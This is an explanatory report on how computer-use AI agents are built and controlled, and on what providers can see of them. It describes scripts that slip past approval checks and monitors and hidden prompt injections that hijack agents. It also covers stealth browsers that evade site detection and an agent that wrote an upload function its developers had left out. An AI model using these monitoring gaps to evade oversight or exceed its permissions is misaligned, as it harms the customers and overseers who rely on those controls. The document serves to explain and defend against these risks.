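OpenAI's first model for this work, `computer-use-preview`, returned one action in each call. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on April 22, 2026 and shut it down on July 23, according to its *Deprecations* page. To keep an old harness working, developers had to change both the model's name and the tool's name, and update the handler to read a list of actions instead of a single one.

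OpenAI warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, compared with at least six months for most generally available ones. Customers who build on a preview can expect to rewrite part of the harness at short notice.

The change from one action per call to a list of actions reduces the number of calls to the model. Each of the insurer's invoices takes nine actions: a click and some typing for each of four fields, then a click on Save. With one action per call, 30 invoices would take 270 calls. If the model puts all nine actions for an invoice in one call, they would take about 30, which is still more than the 20 responses OpenAI's sample harness allows.

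A script can reduce the number further. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends code execution, in which the model writes a short script and the harness runs it in an environment the customer provides. The customer declares a tool that accepts code, and the script's output goes back to the model as text or images. If the environment stays open between calls, the model can reuse variables from earlier scripts.

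Suppose an earlier script has already read the 30 invoices into a list called `invoices`. The model could then write:

```python
for inv in invoices:
    page.get_by_label("Claim number").fill(inv["claim"])
    page.get_by_label("Garage").fill(inv["garage"])
    page.get_by_label("Amount").fill(inv["amount"])
    page.get_by_label("Date").fill(inv["date"])
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Save").click()
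    page.get_by_text("Saved " + inv["claim"]).wait_for(timeout=5000)
```

The script repeats the indented lines for every invoice. It finds each field by its label, so it needs no coordinates. The last line waits up to five seconds for a message with that claim's number, and the script stops with an error if the message doesn't appear. This one request fills 120 fields and presses Save 30 times. With another request to inspect the form and one to check the result, the model might finish the job in three or four exchanges.

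OpenAI promoted this approach in an earlier guide for GPT-5.4, which it had trained to switch between screenshots and code. The guide says scripts can make longer jobs faster and reduce token use, but gives no figures. The example shows that scripts can reduce the number of exchanges, but a script takes longer to write than a click, and a wrong one can waste a whole exchange. OpenAI suggests customers compare tool designs by success rate, time, number of exchanges, recovery from surprises and compliance with their permission rules.

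#### What the model misses while a script runs

If the model worked by clicking, it would usually see the page after each invoice. If the claims system warned that invoice 17 was a duplicate, the next screenshot would show the warning. A script runs without the model until it ends or fails. The last line of the example would stop it at invoice 17. Without that line, the script could run to the end and report success with 14 invoices missing.

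Approval is also harder with a script. A harness that executes clicks can pause before each Save, but a clerk who approves the script approves all 30 saves at once and would have to read code to know that. The provider also sees only what the script returns, which limits its ability to monitor the agent.

OpenAI tells customers to enforce permissions in the helper functions that the script calls and in the environment where it runs. The insurer could provide a `save_invoice` function that pauses for approval if the amount is above $5,000. But the script in the example has direct access to the page, so it could skip the function and press Save itself. To prevent this, the insurer would have to block the script's access to the page or set the limit in the claims system itself. OpenAI says explicitly that restricting which variables a Python script can see is not a security boundary, so that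 would not be enough.

Anthropic is more cautious about code in web pages. A script run by its optional JavaScript tool has all the page's privileges, including access to its cookies, so Anthropic advises enabling the tool only in sessions without credentials. The insurer's claims system needs a login, so this advice would rule out the tool there. Claude can still write scripts in other ways, such as through the command-line tool that Anthropic includes with the computer toolset in its starting example for desktops.

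### What the customer has to build

The providers' sample programs implement the exchange between the model and the customer's software in a page or two of code. Most of the remaining work is limiting what the agent can do and finding out what it did.

#### Isolation

All three providers recommend running the agent in a virtual machine or a container (a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs). OpenAI's desktop example uses a container that has a text editor but none of the host computer's files or passwords. The program that calls OpenAI runs outside the container, so the agent can't read the API key. OpenAI also advises starting the browser with no environment variables, because developers often store passwords and keys in them.

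Isolation protects the insurer's other computers but not the claims system, which the agent has to use to do its job. Giving the agent an account that can enter invoices but not approve payments would limit the damage it could do there.

#### Allowed sites and actions

The customer should list the sites and actions that the task needs and block the rest. The insurer might need to list only one site. Enforcing this in the network is safer than relying on the browser alone, since a script may be able to make its own connections.

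#### Confirmations

The harness also has to pause for the user at some steps. OpenAI wants the user to take over for the last step of a password change and to bypass a browser's security warning. It recommends asking every time before the agent deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. For logins and file uploads, clear permission in the original instruction can be enough.

OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, because a website can read a field before anyone presses Submit. A harness that asks for confirmation only at the Submit button therefore asks too late. OpenAI also advises against asking too early, and says the agent should do the safe work first so that the person can approve a specific step.

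#### Limits and cancellation

A confused agent can repeat the same steps indefinitely, and the customer pays for each round. Google's sample program allows only five rounds. An agent handling thirty invoices would need more rounds if it clicked through them than if it used a script, so developers have to choose a limit that fits the job.

Scripts also need a time limit, enforced by the environment that runs them. OpenAI's sample program waits 30 seconds for a script's result, but OpenAI cautions that this limits only the wait. A script stuck in a loop could keep pressing Save after the program has stopped waiting.

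Cancellation raises the same problem. Ending the conversation with the model doesn't end a script that is already running, so the browser may keep acting after a clerk presses Stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes asynchronous tool calls, which can complicate cancellation because the model continues with other work while the customer's application runs a tool. The application has to track everything it has started so that it can stop all of it.

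Before prompting the model to continue after a cancellation or a refused confirmation, the harness should report which actions have already run. If the clerk stops the agent after 16 invoices and the harness doesn't report them, the model may start again from the first and enter all 16 twice.

#### Checking the result

The model's final message is weak evidence that the job is done. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take and assess a screenshot after each step. This should help, but the model would still be judging its own work.

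OpenAI's desktop example has a better check. The model types a short note in the text editor and saves it. Separate code then reads the file and compares it with the expected text. The program also does not start if the note already exists, because a file left over from an earlier run would make a failed run look successful.

The insurer could search the claims system for all 30 claim numbers before and after the run, and compare each amount with the original invoice. This would catch a missing entry, a wrong amount or a duplicate, but not a mistake the garage made on the invoice.

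These checks are also useful when the provider changes the model. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how it encoded images for them that had made them worse at visual tasks, including computer use. OpenAI recommended that customers rerun their evaluations. A customer with a set of test invoices could do that in an afternoon instead of relying on clerks to report problems.

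### Why customers accept the work

#### Desktop programs and internal networks

A customer that runs its own harness can give the agent access to desktop programs and internal websites that a cloud browser can't reach. OpenAI tells developers to use a virtual machine for programs installed on a computer. The insurer can open its claims system in a browser on the office network without exposing the system to the internet. A self-hosted sandbox for OpenAI's Agents API would not be enough, because the agent could run commands on the network but not click through the entry page.

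#### Custody of data

With a customer-run agent, the login session, downloads and uploaded files stay in an environment the customer chose. The provider still receives whatever the harness returns, but the customer can limit this, for example by having the harness return only a form's fields instead of the whole page.

The rules on data storage can also be more favourable for these tools. Anthropic's browser use tool is eligible for Zero Data Retention, and so is its computer toolset, except with certain models, while Claude Managed Agents generally isn't. This difference alone could decide the choice for a customer who can't let the provider store its data.

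#### Choice of model

A customer who owns the harness can change the model and keep the environment, the list of allowed sites and the result checks. The insurer might start with GPT-6 Astra and later try GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI describes as a fast model suited to precise computer use. Moving to another provider takes more work because message formats, coordinate systems and error rules differ. If the developers have kept the provider-specific code in one part of the harness, they only need to replace that part.

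Companies that already have software for automating browsers can often keep it. OpenAI lets them describe their existing operations to the model as ordinary functions. For example, an insurer with a well-tested function for saving an invoice could let the model call that function without giving it control of a mouse. The agent would be less able to adapt to unexpected pages, but this is probably the safer design for a form that rarely changes.

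Building all this makes sense for the insurer if the clerks enter thousands of invoices a month. A company that wants to compare prices on a few public websites would gain little from the work and would be better off with a provider-hosted agent.

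## Open-source agents, rented browsers and the provider's apps on the user's device

A customer who wants to run an agent can use free software for the harness and rent a browser or desktop from one of several companies. A person who can't program can let an app from OpenAI or Anthropic work on their own computer. A single click may therefore involve three companies, only some of which can stop it.

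### Browser Use, an open-source agent

Browser Use is a browser agent that anyone can download, change and run for free. The company behind it, also called Browser Use, charges for its models and cloud browsers.

#### From numbered buttons to Python

Until recently, Browser Use numbered the controls on each page. According to Pydantic's *Browser Use*, a guide to calling the agent from other software, the harness gave the model a list of numbered elements, with a screenshot if the customer wanted one. For the DMV booking site, a simplified list might have looked like this:

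```text
[1] button "New appointment"
[2] textbox "Postcode"
[3] button "Find offices"
```

The model then chose from a fixed set of actions, such as typing into element 2 or clicking element 3. By default, it could request four actions at a time, as Browser Use's *All Parameters* explains, and the harness skipped the remaining actions if the page changed.

Version 1.0 came out on November 10, 2026 and replaced the menu with code. The company's co-founder, Gregor Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, describes an agent that writes Python and runs it in a session that stays open between requests. The code controls Chrome through the DevTools Protocol. To look for an appointment, the model might write:

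```python
new_tab("https://dmv.example.gov/book")
wait_for_load()
fill_input("#postcode", "94110")
js("document.querySelector('#find-offices').click()")
wait_for_load()
print(js("document.querySelector('#offices').innerText"))
```

The harness includes these helper functions. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent can also use them, lists other helpers for clicking at coordinates and taking screenshots.

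The last line prints the list of offices, and the printed text goes back to the model. The model could also print the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. The model chooses how much of the page to read, which saves tokens on long pages. But if the code prints only the list, the model won't receive the text of a banner above it saying that one office has closed.

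Each request to the model produces one piece of code like this. Browser Use ends a run after 100 requests or 1,700 seconds (about 28 minutes) unless the customer changes the limits. It reserves the last request for returning what the agent has found so far.

#### An agent that writes its own tools

Zunic argues in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* that ready-made commands for clicking and typing hinder a capable model. Early versions of Browser Use contained thousands of lines of code for finding and clicking elements. The company replaced that code with a harness of about 600 lines, some of which the agent can edit while it works.

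In one run, the agent had no function for uploading files because the developers had forgotten to include one. The agent wrote the function itself and uploaded the file, and the developers found out later from the record of code changes. When a 12 MB file exceeded the connection's limit of about 10 MB, the agent switched to sending it in pieces.

These anecdotes show that the agent is resourceful, but they don't give a failure rate. Anthropic's browser tool has file uploads off by default. That safeguard works there, but leaving out an upload function doesn't prevent uploads by an agent that can write its own. An instruction hidden in a web page could prompt the agent to write one. The customer has to set limits that the agent's code can't change, such as a container with few files in it, a firewall or an account with few rights.

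#### Which model, and whose browser

The customer can choose the model in one line of code. Version 1.0 has built-in connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and supports others through Pydantic's library. For the older version, Browser Use's *Supported Models* lists more than 15 providers and any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

By default, the agent uses Browser Use's own model, bu-4.0, and a browser in Browser Use Cloud, so only the harness runs on the customer's machine. A company that adopts the open-source agent to keep its data in-house has to change both the model and the browser.

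An agent can use a browser on the customer's own computer in three ways. It can start a fresh browser with an empty profile, open a temporary copy of the customer's Chrome profile, or take control of the Chrome that is already open, with all its logins. Zunic warns that the first two open a debugging port without a password. On a shared machine, another user could take over the agent's browser through that port.

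#### Safeguards and their limits

The agent can visit any site unless the customer sets a list of permitted domains. If the customer lists only the DMV's site, the harness refuses to open other addresses, and in most modes the browser also blocks links and redirects that lead elsewhere. But the DMV's page can still exchange data with other servers, and the agent's Python code can make its own connections. Zunic calls the list "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox" and recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted tasks. The container would also need its own network rules to stop a hijacked agent from sending data out.

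Passwords have similar partial protection. The customer gives the harness a password under a name, and the model uses that name in its command to type the password. The harness removes the password from any text it returns to the model. This helps keep passwords out of logs, but code written by the model can still read the password, and a screenshot may show it.

After each run, the harness sends the same model one more request, asking whether the task succeeded and whether the run shows signs of prompt injection. This could alert a customer to an attack they would otherwise have missed, but it comes too late to prevent one. A model that followed an injected instruction during the task may also fail to detect it in the review.

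The Browser Use library appears to have no built-in confirmation before bookings or payments. AI Agent Index's *Browser Use*, which covers the product in 2025, found no approval requirements and no technical guardrails, although the user could pause or stop the agent at any time. Zunic lists human approval for sensitive steps only among the options for enterprise customers. In the DMV example, ChatGPT's cloud browser would pause before the click that books the slot. Browser Use would normally book it unless the customer had built in a pause or told the agent to stop there.

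Other developers can package the agent with stricter settings. Pydantic's version, built on the older Browser Use, turns off file reading and uploads, blocks addresses on the customer's own machine and stops after 50 requests. A buyer therefore can't judge a product's safety by whether it contains Browser Use.

### Stagehand, where the customer writes the steps

Stagehand is an open-source library from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers. Its latest version has no agent that accepts a whole task. In *Migrate Browser Use to v4*, Browserbase tells customers to write out the steps and use a model only where a step needs judgement.

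A DMV script could use ordinary code to open the site and fill in the postcode, then call `extract()`, which has a model read the free slots and return them in a fixed format. Ordinary code would then choose the earliest weekday morning. If the booking button differed between offices, the script could call `act()` with a written description of the button.

Customers who want a model to choose each step can give it Stagehand's functions as tools. One of them, `page.snapshot()`, returns the accessibility tree as text and a map that links each entry in the tree to a location in the page. The model chooses an entry, and the code clicks the matching element without using coordinates.

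Browserbase prefers to have a coding assistant write the script once, so that later runs need a model for only a few steps or none. A step that runs without a model isn't vulnerable to prompt injection and uses no tokens. But the script may break when the DMV redesigns its site, and someone then has to have the assistant rewrite the broken step.

Browserbase also warns that a failed `act()` may have clicked, submitted or paid before the error appeared, so repeating it could book two appointments. This risk applies to every agent described here. Repeating `observe()` is safe because it only plans the action.

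Stagehand works with models from several providers and can run the browser on the customer's machine or at Browserbase. It keeps passwords out of the model's input by inserting them locally, but if the customer has turned on Browserbase's caching service, the passwords also go to that service. Browserbase therefore advises turning caching off for steps that use passwords.

### Running the model locally

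The developer of an open-weight model has published the files needed to run it. A customer can install such a model with a program such as Ollama and connect it to Browser Use and a browser on the same machine. The screenshots and prompts then don't go to a model provider, and no provider can refuse a request, close the account or retire the model.

Browser Use has released such a model itself, BU-30B-A3B-Preview. According to the company's changelog, it has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and can complete about 200 tasks per dollar of computing. Browser Use Cloud doesn't offer it, so customers have to run it on hardware they own or rent.

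Small models can struggle with the format of action requests as well as with the task. Browser Use warns in its guide to the older version that smaller Qwen models may put a web address in the wrong place in the request. The harness can't execute such a request, so the run may fail before the agent opens a page.

Running the model locally doesn't make a run completely private. Even if the browser is local too, the Browser Use library by default sends the company behind it a report on each run. The report includes the addresses visited, with query strings removed, and the result, with emails and credentials removed. It doesn't include the task's wording. Customers can turn these reports off.

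The clinic also has to supply every safeguard itself. No provider is checking the agent's requests, so if the agent starts entering patients' details on the wrong site, it will continue until the clinic's software or staff stop it.

### Rented browsers and desktops

Customers who choose the model and write the harness can still rent the environment from companies such as Browserbase, Browser Use, Daytona, E2B and Steel.

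OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) includes a complete example of an agent filling in a conference registration form. The loop runs in a notebook (an interactive program) on the developer's machine, and Daytona hosts the desktop. The model and Daytona communicate only through the notebook. When the model requests a click, the notebook translates the request into a Daytona command, and Daytona moves the mouse. The keys for both services stay in the notebook, where the agent can't access them.

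The translation isn't perfect. For example, Daytona's desktop doesn't support horizontal scrolling, so the notebook ignores those requests and logs a warning for the developer. OpenAI's model gets only a screenshot back, so it may try to scroll sideways again.

#### What the rental company can record

In OpenAI's example, the notebook uses Daytona to record the session, and the developer downloads the video afterwards. The run also appears in an OpenAI dashboard. To investigate a mistake, a developer can compare the actions the model requested with what happened on the screen.

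Recording settings differ between companies and even within one. According to Browser Use's changelog, Browser Use Cloud records tasks started through its website by default, but not those started through its API. Browserbase offers recordings, a live view of the browser and details of its network traffic.

The rental company can see the session even with recording turned off, because the browser runs on its machines and the pages, cookies and typed passwords all pass through them. A customer with confidential data needs a contract about what the company may keep. Browser Use offers enterprise customers zero data retention and browsers that run on the customer's own systems.

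By default, the Browser Use library prints a link to a live view of the cloud browser, and anyone with the link can control the browser. Servers often save printed messages in log files, so a colleague who can read the log might be able to take over a logged-in session.

The same feature can help a person take over from the script. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes how a person can open a live browser session, complete a login or CAPTCHA, and hand control back. The model provider doesn't have to support this, because the person works directly in the rented browser.

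#### What it can stop

The rental company can shut down the browser, which stops the agent immediately. It may also offer narrower limits. Browser Use Cloud lets customers cap the cost of each run, and its enterprise customers can block domains, downloads and uploads.

Judging a single click is much harder for a company that supplies only the environment. Daytona might receive a command to click at x = 512 and y = 742 without the instruction that led to it. Even if it examined the screen and saw a button marked "Pay", it would not know whether the user wanted to pay.

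Some companies run the agent as well as the browser, so they also receive the instruction. Hyperbrowser hosts the open-source Browser Use agent, and Browser Use has its own hosted version. When that version runs on Browser Use's own model, it is provider-hosted in the same sense as ChatGPT's cloud browser. If the customer chooses Claude Fable 5 instead, Anthropic supplies only the model, and Browser Use is Anthropic's customer.

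#### Browsers built to avoid detection

Rental companies can also undo restrictions a provider builds into its own product. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests so websites can recognise them, and has told the agent not to disguise the browser. Steel's *OpenAI Computer Use* offers OpenAI's model a browser with proxies, a stealth mode and automatic CAPTCHA solving. Steel says these options don't change the agent loop, so the model may receive the same kind of screenshots and make the same requests as in an ordinary browser.

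Browser Use's cloud browsers use stealth measures and solve CAPTCHAs by default. The AI Agent Index found no sign that Browser Use's traffic identified itself to websites as coming from an agent. A website owner can reliably block ChatGPT's cloud browser, but may therefore not notice the same OpenAI model operating a rented browser.

### The provider's software on the user's device

OpenAI and Anthropic also make apps and browser extensions that act on the user's own computer. The provider's software still executes the clicks, so the provider can add permissions and confirmations.

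#### Atlas and what replaced it

OpenAI first built this kind of agent into a separate browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it released for the Mac in October 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced a preview of the browser's agent mode for the Plus, Pro and Business plans.

Atlas lasted less than ten months. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) reported the decision to shut it down on July 10. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* confirms the decision and says Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend* repeated that date shortly before the shutdown. OpenAI told users to move to another browser because Atlas might no longer receive security updates.

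Atlas also showed that a provider can control an agent while giving employers little control over it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that administrators could turn the agent off but could not set a list of permitted sites or export logs of what it did. OpenAI advised businesses not to use Atlas with confidential data.

OpenAI moved these functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. In the app's built-in browser, the user and the agent see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the agent can work across several tabs, download files and wait while the user signs in. The agent asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a looser setting.

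#### An extension with broad permissions

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the extension for sites that need the user's existing login, such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. With that login, the extension can reach pages that the cloud browser can't. A clerk at the insurer could have it enter invoices in the claims system without waiting for developers to build a harness. But the insurer couldn't write a driver that rejects unknown claim numbers, so it would have to rely on OpenAI's confirmations and the limits in the claims system.

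Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, see the browsing history from all signed-in devices and manage downloads. OpenAI applies narrower rules, using confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites. If the clerk has approved only the claims system, OpenAI's software keeps the agent out of the clerk's email, but Chrome's permissions would still allow the extension to access it. A fault in OpenAI's software could expose much more than the claims system.

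#### Claude in Chrome and Cowork

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension, acts in the user's own browser with the accounts the user has already signed in to. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one automated check looks for prompt injections in the content Claude receives, and another examines each action before it runs. Suspicious actions are blocked or held for the user's approval. Claude cannot access some sites, such as those known for pirated content, and it asks before opening a financial site. Administrators can restrict the agent further, for example to a list of approved sites.

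The user can weaken these protections. The default setting in the extension's side panel lets Claude carry out actions it judges to be low-risk, and a stricter one lets the user review every action. Anthropic warns that under a third setting, "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic wrote the harness, so it decides which of these settings the user can choose.

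Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, has had its own browser since August 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a panel in the desktop app where Claude can fill in forms or copy figures from a dashboard while the user does something else. The browser starts without the user's logins, although the user can import them. A user can start a task from a phone, but Anthropic says the browser works only while the desktop app is open and online. An overnight task would stop if the computer went to sleep, whereas a task in ChatGPT's cloud browser could continue.

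A separate browser partly addresses a common criticism of agents that run on the user's device. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an agent added to someone's everyday browser gets the same access to accounts and data as the person. Claude starts with much less access in Cowork's browser, but the separation weakens with use. Once the user signs in to a site there, Claude can keep that login for later tasks on the same computer, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*.

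Anthropic says no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications during desktop computer use. The company relies instead on permission for each app, a blocklist and scans for prompt injection.

#### When the provider also makes the browser

Google can enforce limits on its own agent inside Chrome. Google describes one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a shop's page contains an advert from a site on neither list, Chrome can leave the advert out of what the model receives, so an instruction hidden in the advert can't hijack the agent. To add a site to either list, the agent needs approval from a separate part of the system that untrusted pages can't influence.

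### Who can stop the next click

| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use library, default settings | Browser Use | Open-source code on the customer's machine | Browser Use Cloud |
| Browser Use library, local settings | Customer's hardware | Open-source code on the customer's machine | Customer's own browser |
| Browser Use's hosted agent | Browser Use or another provider | Browser Use | Browser Use Cloud |
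| Stagehand with a rented browser | A provider chosen by the customer or by Browserbase | Customer's script | Browserbase |
| OpenAI's Daytona example | OpenAI | Customer's notebook | Daytona |
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | OpenAI | OpenAI's app on the user's computer | Browser inside the app |
| ChatGPT's Chrome extension | OpenAI | OpenAI's app and extension | User's Chrome |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, including the extension | User's Chrome |
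| Cowork's built-in browser | Anthropic | Anthropic's app on the user's computer | Browser inside the app |

The provider's power depends mainly on the harness, because the harness controls whether each action request is executed. Suppose Claude issues a request to click a "Pay" button. In Claude in Chrome, under the default setting, Anthropic's software checks the request first and can hold it until the user approves. If a customer runs Claude through the Browser Use library, the request arrives as Python code and the customer's machine runs it. Anthropic could have trained Claude not to write the code, or refused to return it, but it can't hold the click for approval.

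A company can write the harness and still lack this power. Browser Use's customers, for example, can edit its library and remove any check. OpenAI and Anthropic keep more control over their apps because they decide which settings users can change.

Controlling the environment gives a company the cruder power to shut it down. Browserbase can close its browser in the middle of a payment, and a user can do the same by quitting Chrome, but neither can undo a payment that the shop has already received.

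## What the provider can see

A provider can't stop a harmful click that it doesn't know about. OpenAI can inspect the page in ChatGPT's cloud browser at any moment because its own software operates the browser. When a customer, such as an insurer, runs an agent on its own computers, OpenAI sees only what the model wrote and what the customer's harness sent back.

Providers don't necessarily collect everything they could, or store everything they collect. A provider may scan a screenshot for signs of an attack and discard it a moment later.

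### The records in each arrangement

In the table, "can collect" means that the provider's software has access to the record, whether or not the provider saves it.

| Record | Provider-hosted agent | Provider's app on the user's device | Customer-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Can collect | Can collect | Only what the customer forwards |
| Action requests | Always has them | Always has them | Always has them |
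| Whether each action ran | Can collect | Can collect | Only if the customer reports it |
| Screenshots and page text | Can collect | Can collect | Only if the customer sends them |
| Network traffic | Can collect | Can collect some, depending on the app's access | Only if the customer sends a log |
| Files | Can collect those in its browser and virtual machine | Can collect those the app can open | Only if the customer sends them |
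| The website's own database | Never, apart from what the site displays | Never, apart from what the site displays | Never, apart from what the customer passes on |

The provider always has the action requests because its own model produces them.

Even when a provider hosts the agent, it may not see the user's original wording. For example, if an insurer builds a claims agent on OpenAI's Agents API, the insurer's application may reword a clerk's task before sending it to OpenAI. In ChatGPT, the user types the request directly into OpenAI's product.

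Network traffic can reveal things that never appear on the screen. While an agent types a phone number into a form, the page might also send the number to an advertising company. OpenAI could log that transfer in its cloud browser. With a customer-run agent, the provider would see it only if the harness returned a traffic log, for example through the network tool that Anthropic leaves off by default.

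The provider cannot access a website's database in any arrangement. For example, a mechanic could cancel a repair appointment an hour after an agent sees the confirmation page, and a hosted agent would have to open the site again to find out.

If a customer hosts its own sandbox for the Agents API, OpenAI still gets whatever the agent reads there, but it doesn't automatically receive the other files on the machine.

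### What the companies say they collect

OpenAI has described the records of its older hosted products in the most detail. Its help page for ChatGPT agent, a product it has since withdrawn, lists chats, browsing history and screenshots among the records OpenAI kept until the user deleted them. OpenAI then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. The page doesn't mention a full log of network traffic, although OpenAI ran the browser and could have made one.

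OpenAI (2025) described a monitor in Operator that checked the current screenshot for prompt injection and could pause the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) added that both automated systems and people would check customers' use of the agent for abuse.

OpenAI is less specific about ChatGPT Work. According to its cloud browser guide, users' ChatGPT data-control settings govern information from the websites the agent uses. Shlok's replay timeline shows that OpenAI stores at least some earlier states of the browser, but not how many or for how long.

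Developers who use the Agents API can inspect much of the record themselves. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a dashboard with each session's model responses and tool calls, including those of subagents (agents to which the main one delegates work). But OpenAI doesn't tell developers whether it has cut off a command's output, so someone investigating a mistake can't assume the last line in the log is the last line the command printed.

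#### What an employer can see

An employer may see less than the provider does. With ChatGPT agent, a company's compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions on its virtual computer. If an employee's agent deleted a file, auditors might have found the request and the final answer in those logs, but not the click that deleted the file.

OpenAI later gave employers more detail for a different product, workspace agents, which staff build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators can get a trace of every run and a record of each call to a connected app. Nearly all events should appear in the exported logs within 30 minutes, so administrators can use the logs to investigate a problem the same day but not to stop a payment.

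#### Customer-run agents and apps

Anthropic says that with its customer-run computer use tool, the customer's environment stores the screenshots, keyboard inputs and files. Anthropic processes the screenshots that the harness returns, and automated classifiers scan them for prompt injection. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn off this scan. Anthropic can examine a screenshot without keeping it. Whether it keeps a copy depends on the model and the customer's agreement.

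An agent that runs on a laptop may still leave records with the provider. Anthropic's Compliance API is a service that organisations can use to audit their employees' use of Claude. For organisations that use it, Anthropic keeps transcripts from local sessions in apps such as Cowork and Claude Code for six years by default, according to its *API and data retention*. Organisations can set a different period.

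### Twelve actions, three different records

Suppose an insurer's agent has to request a repair estimate through a form on a garage's public website. The form has five fields: name, registration number, claim number, preferred date and phone number. The agent needs two actions for each field (clicking it and filling it in), one to tick a consent box and one to press Send, or twelve in total.

Each action leaves the screen in a new state, so there are twelve states after the blank form. The insurer could run the task in three ways:

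| Method | Screen states that can reach the provider | What else the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted browser | Up to 12 | Every action request, and whether it ran |
| Customer-run, in batches with a screenshot after every third action | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Every action request, and any results the harness returns |
| Customer-run, with one script that returns one line of text | 0 | The script and the line of text |

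These figures are illustrative. A hosted agent may also work in batches, so its model might receive only four screenshots. The provider's software could still capture the other eight states, but only if the provider designed it to.

The states missing from the screenshots can matter. Suppose the agent's eighth action enters a date on which the garage is closed, and a warning appears beside the field until the agent clicks the phone field in the ninth action. A hosted browser could record the warning, but in the batched run the harness takes screenshots after the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth actions, so neither the model nor the provider receives an image of it.

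With the script, the provider might receive only "Request sent". It can read the script and see which date the model chose, but it can't see how the page responded. If the script contains conditions, the provider may not know which lines ran.

The insurer could close much of this gap by having the script return one screenshot after it enters the date and another when it finishes. The provider would then have two screenshots instead of none, including one that shows the warning.

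### A screenshot from the customer is a report

In a hosted browser, the provider's own software takes the screenshot. When the customer runs the agent, the customer's harness takes it, and the provider has no independent view of the screen, so it relies on the customer's image to know what happened.

The report can be wrong by accident. If the harness takes a screenshot before the page has finished loading, the image may show an empty form even though the garage has already received the request. The model might then fill in the form again and send a second request. To the provider, the first attempt would look like a failure.

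Customers may also have good reasons to edit what they send back to the provider. A hospital might black out names in a screenshot to protect its patients. The provider can't always tell a deliberate omission like this from a fault in the harness, and it can check even less when the result is text such as "OK".

The provider may not know who the end user is either. If 200 clerks use an agent through the insurer's account, their requests may all reach the provider under the same name. Anthropic's optional user profile feature lets a business supply information about its end customers. Without such information, the provider might notice unusual activity but be unable to tell whether it came from one clerk or many.

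The provider also can't see the rest of the customer's application. For example, the model may return a repair cost of $1,250, which a separate program then uses to approve a payment. The provider receives the request to read the cost but nothing about the payment. If the application uses models from several companies, each company sees only its own part of the task.

The customer is usually better placed to investigate because it can compare the action requests with its harness log, the browser's traffic and the records in its own systems. The provider would have to ask the customer for all three.

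### What a hosted agent keeps from the model and from staff

#### Passwords and takeovers

A provider can also limit what it records in its own browser. ChatGPT Work's sign-in form, for example, sends the password straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model, and OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't store it. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing in the sign-in request and the destination for the user's details.

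The password still passes through a browser that OpenAI runs, so the user has to trust OpenAI's software to handle it as described. Once the user has signed in, the agent can read what is in the account, such as the bills and home address on an electricity supplier's site. The login stays in the cloud browser until it expires or the user clears it.

ChatGPT agent handled logins through takeovers, and OpenAI said it took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. OpenAI's current guide to the cloud browser includes no such statement. Users are therefore better off entering passwords in the sign-in form where they can, since a takeover may not be private.

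#### Human review and training

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent allowed a limited number of staff and outside contractors to view users' content, including screenshots. They could view it to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logged this access.

By default, OpenAI did not train its models on data from business, enterprise and education customers. Individual subscribers could turn training off in their settings, but this did not delete their chats or screenshots, or prevent staff from examining them in an abuse investigation.

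Developers get stronger protection by default because OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. This covers an insurer that builds its own agent, but OpenAI may still store the agent's screenshots for other reasons.

### Retention and zero-retention agreements

Abuse monitoring logs for OpenAI's API can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI normally deletes these logs within 30 days. The Responses API, which customers use to access the computer tool, separately stores responses for at least 30 days by default so that an application can continue the conversation.

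Developers can turn off the second kind by setting `store` to false, as OpenAI's sample programs do, but this doesn't turn off the abuse logs. To keep their content out of those logs, customers need OpenAI's approval for Zero Data Retention or a similar arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring.

| Service | How long the provider normally keeps content | Zero Data Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer tool | Abuse logs up to 30 days, and responses at least 30 days unless turned off | With approval |
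| OpenAI's Agents API | Sessions until the customer deletes them, and abuse logs up to 30 days | No |
| Anthropic's computer and browser tools, most models | 30 days under the standard setting | By agreement |
| The same tools with Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days | Only by special permission |
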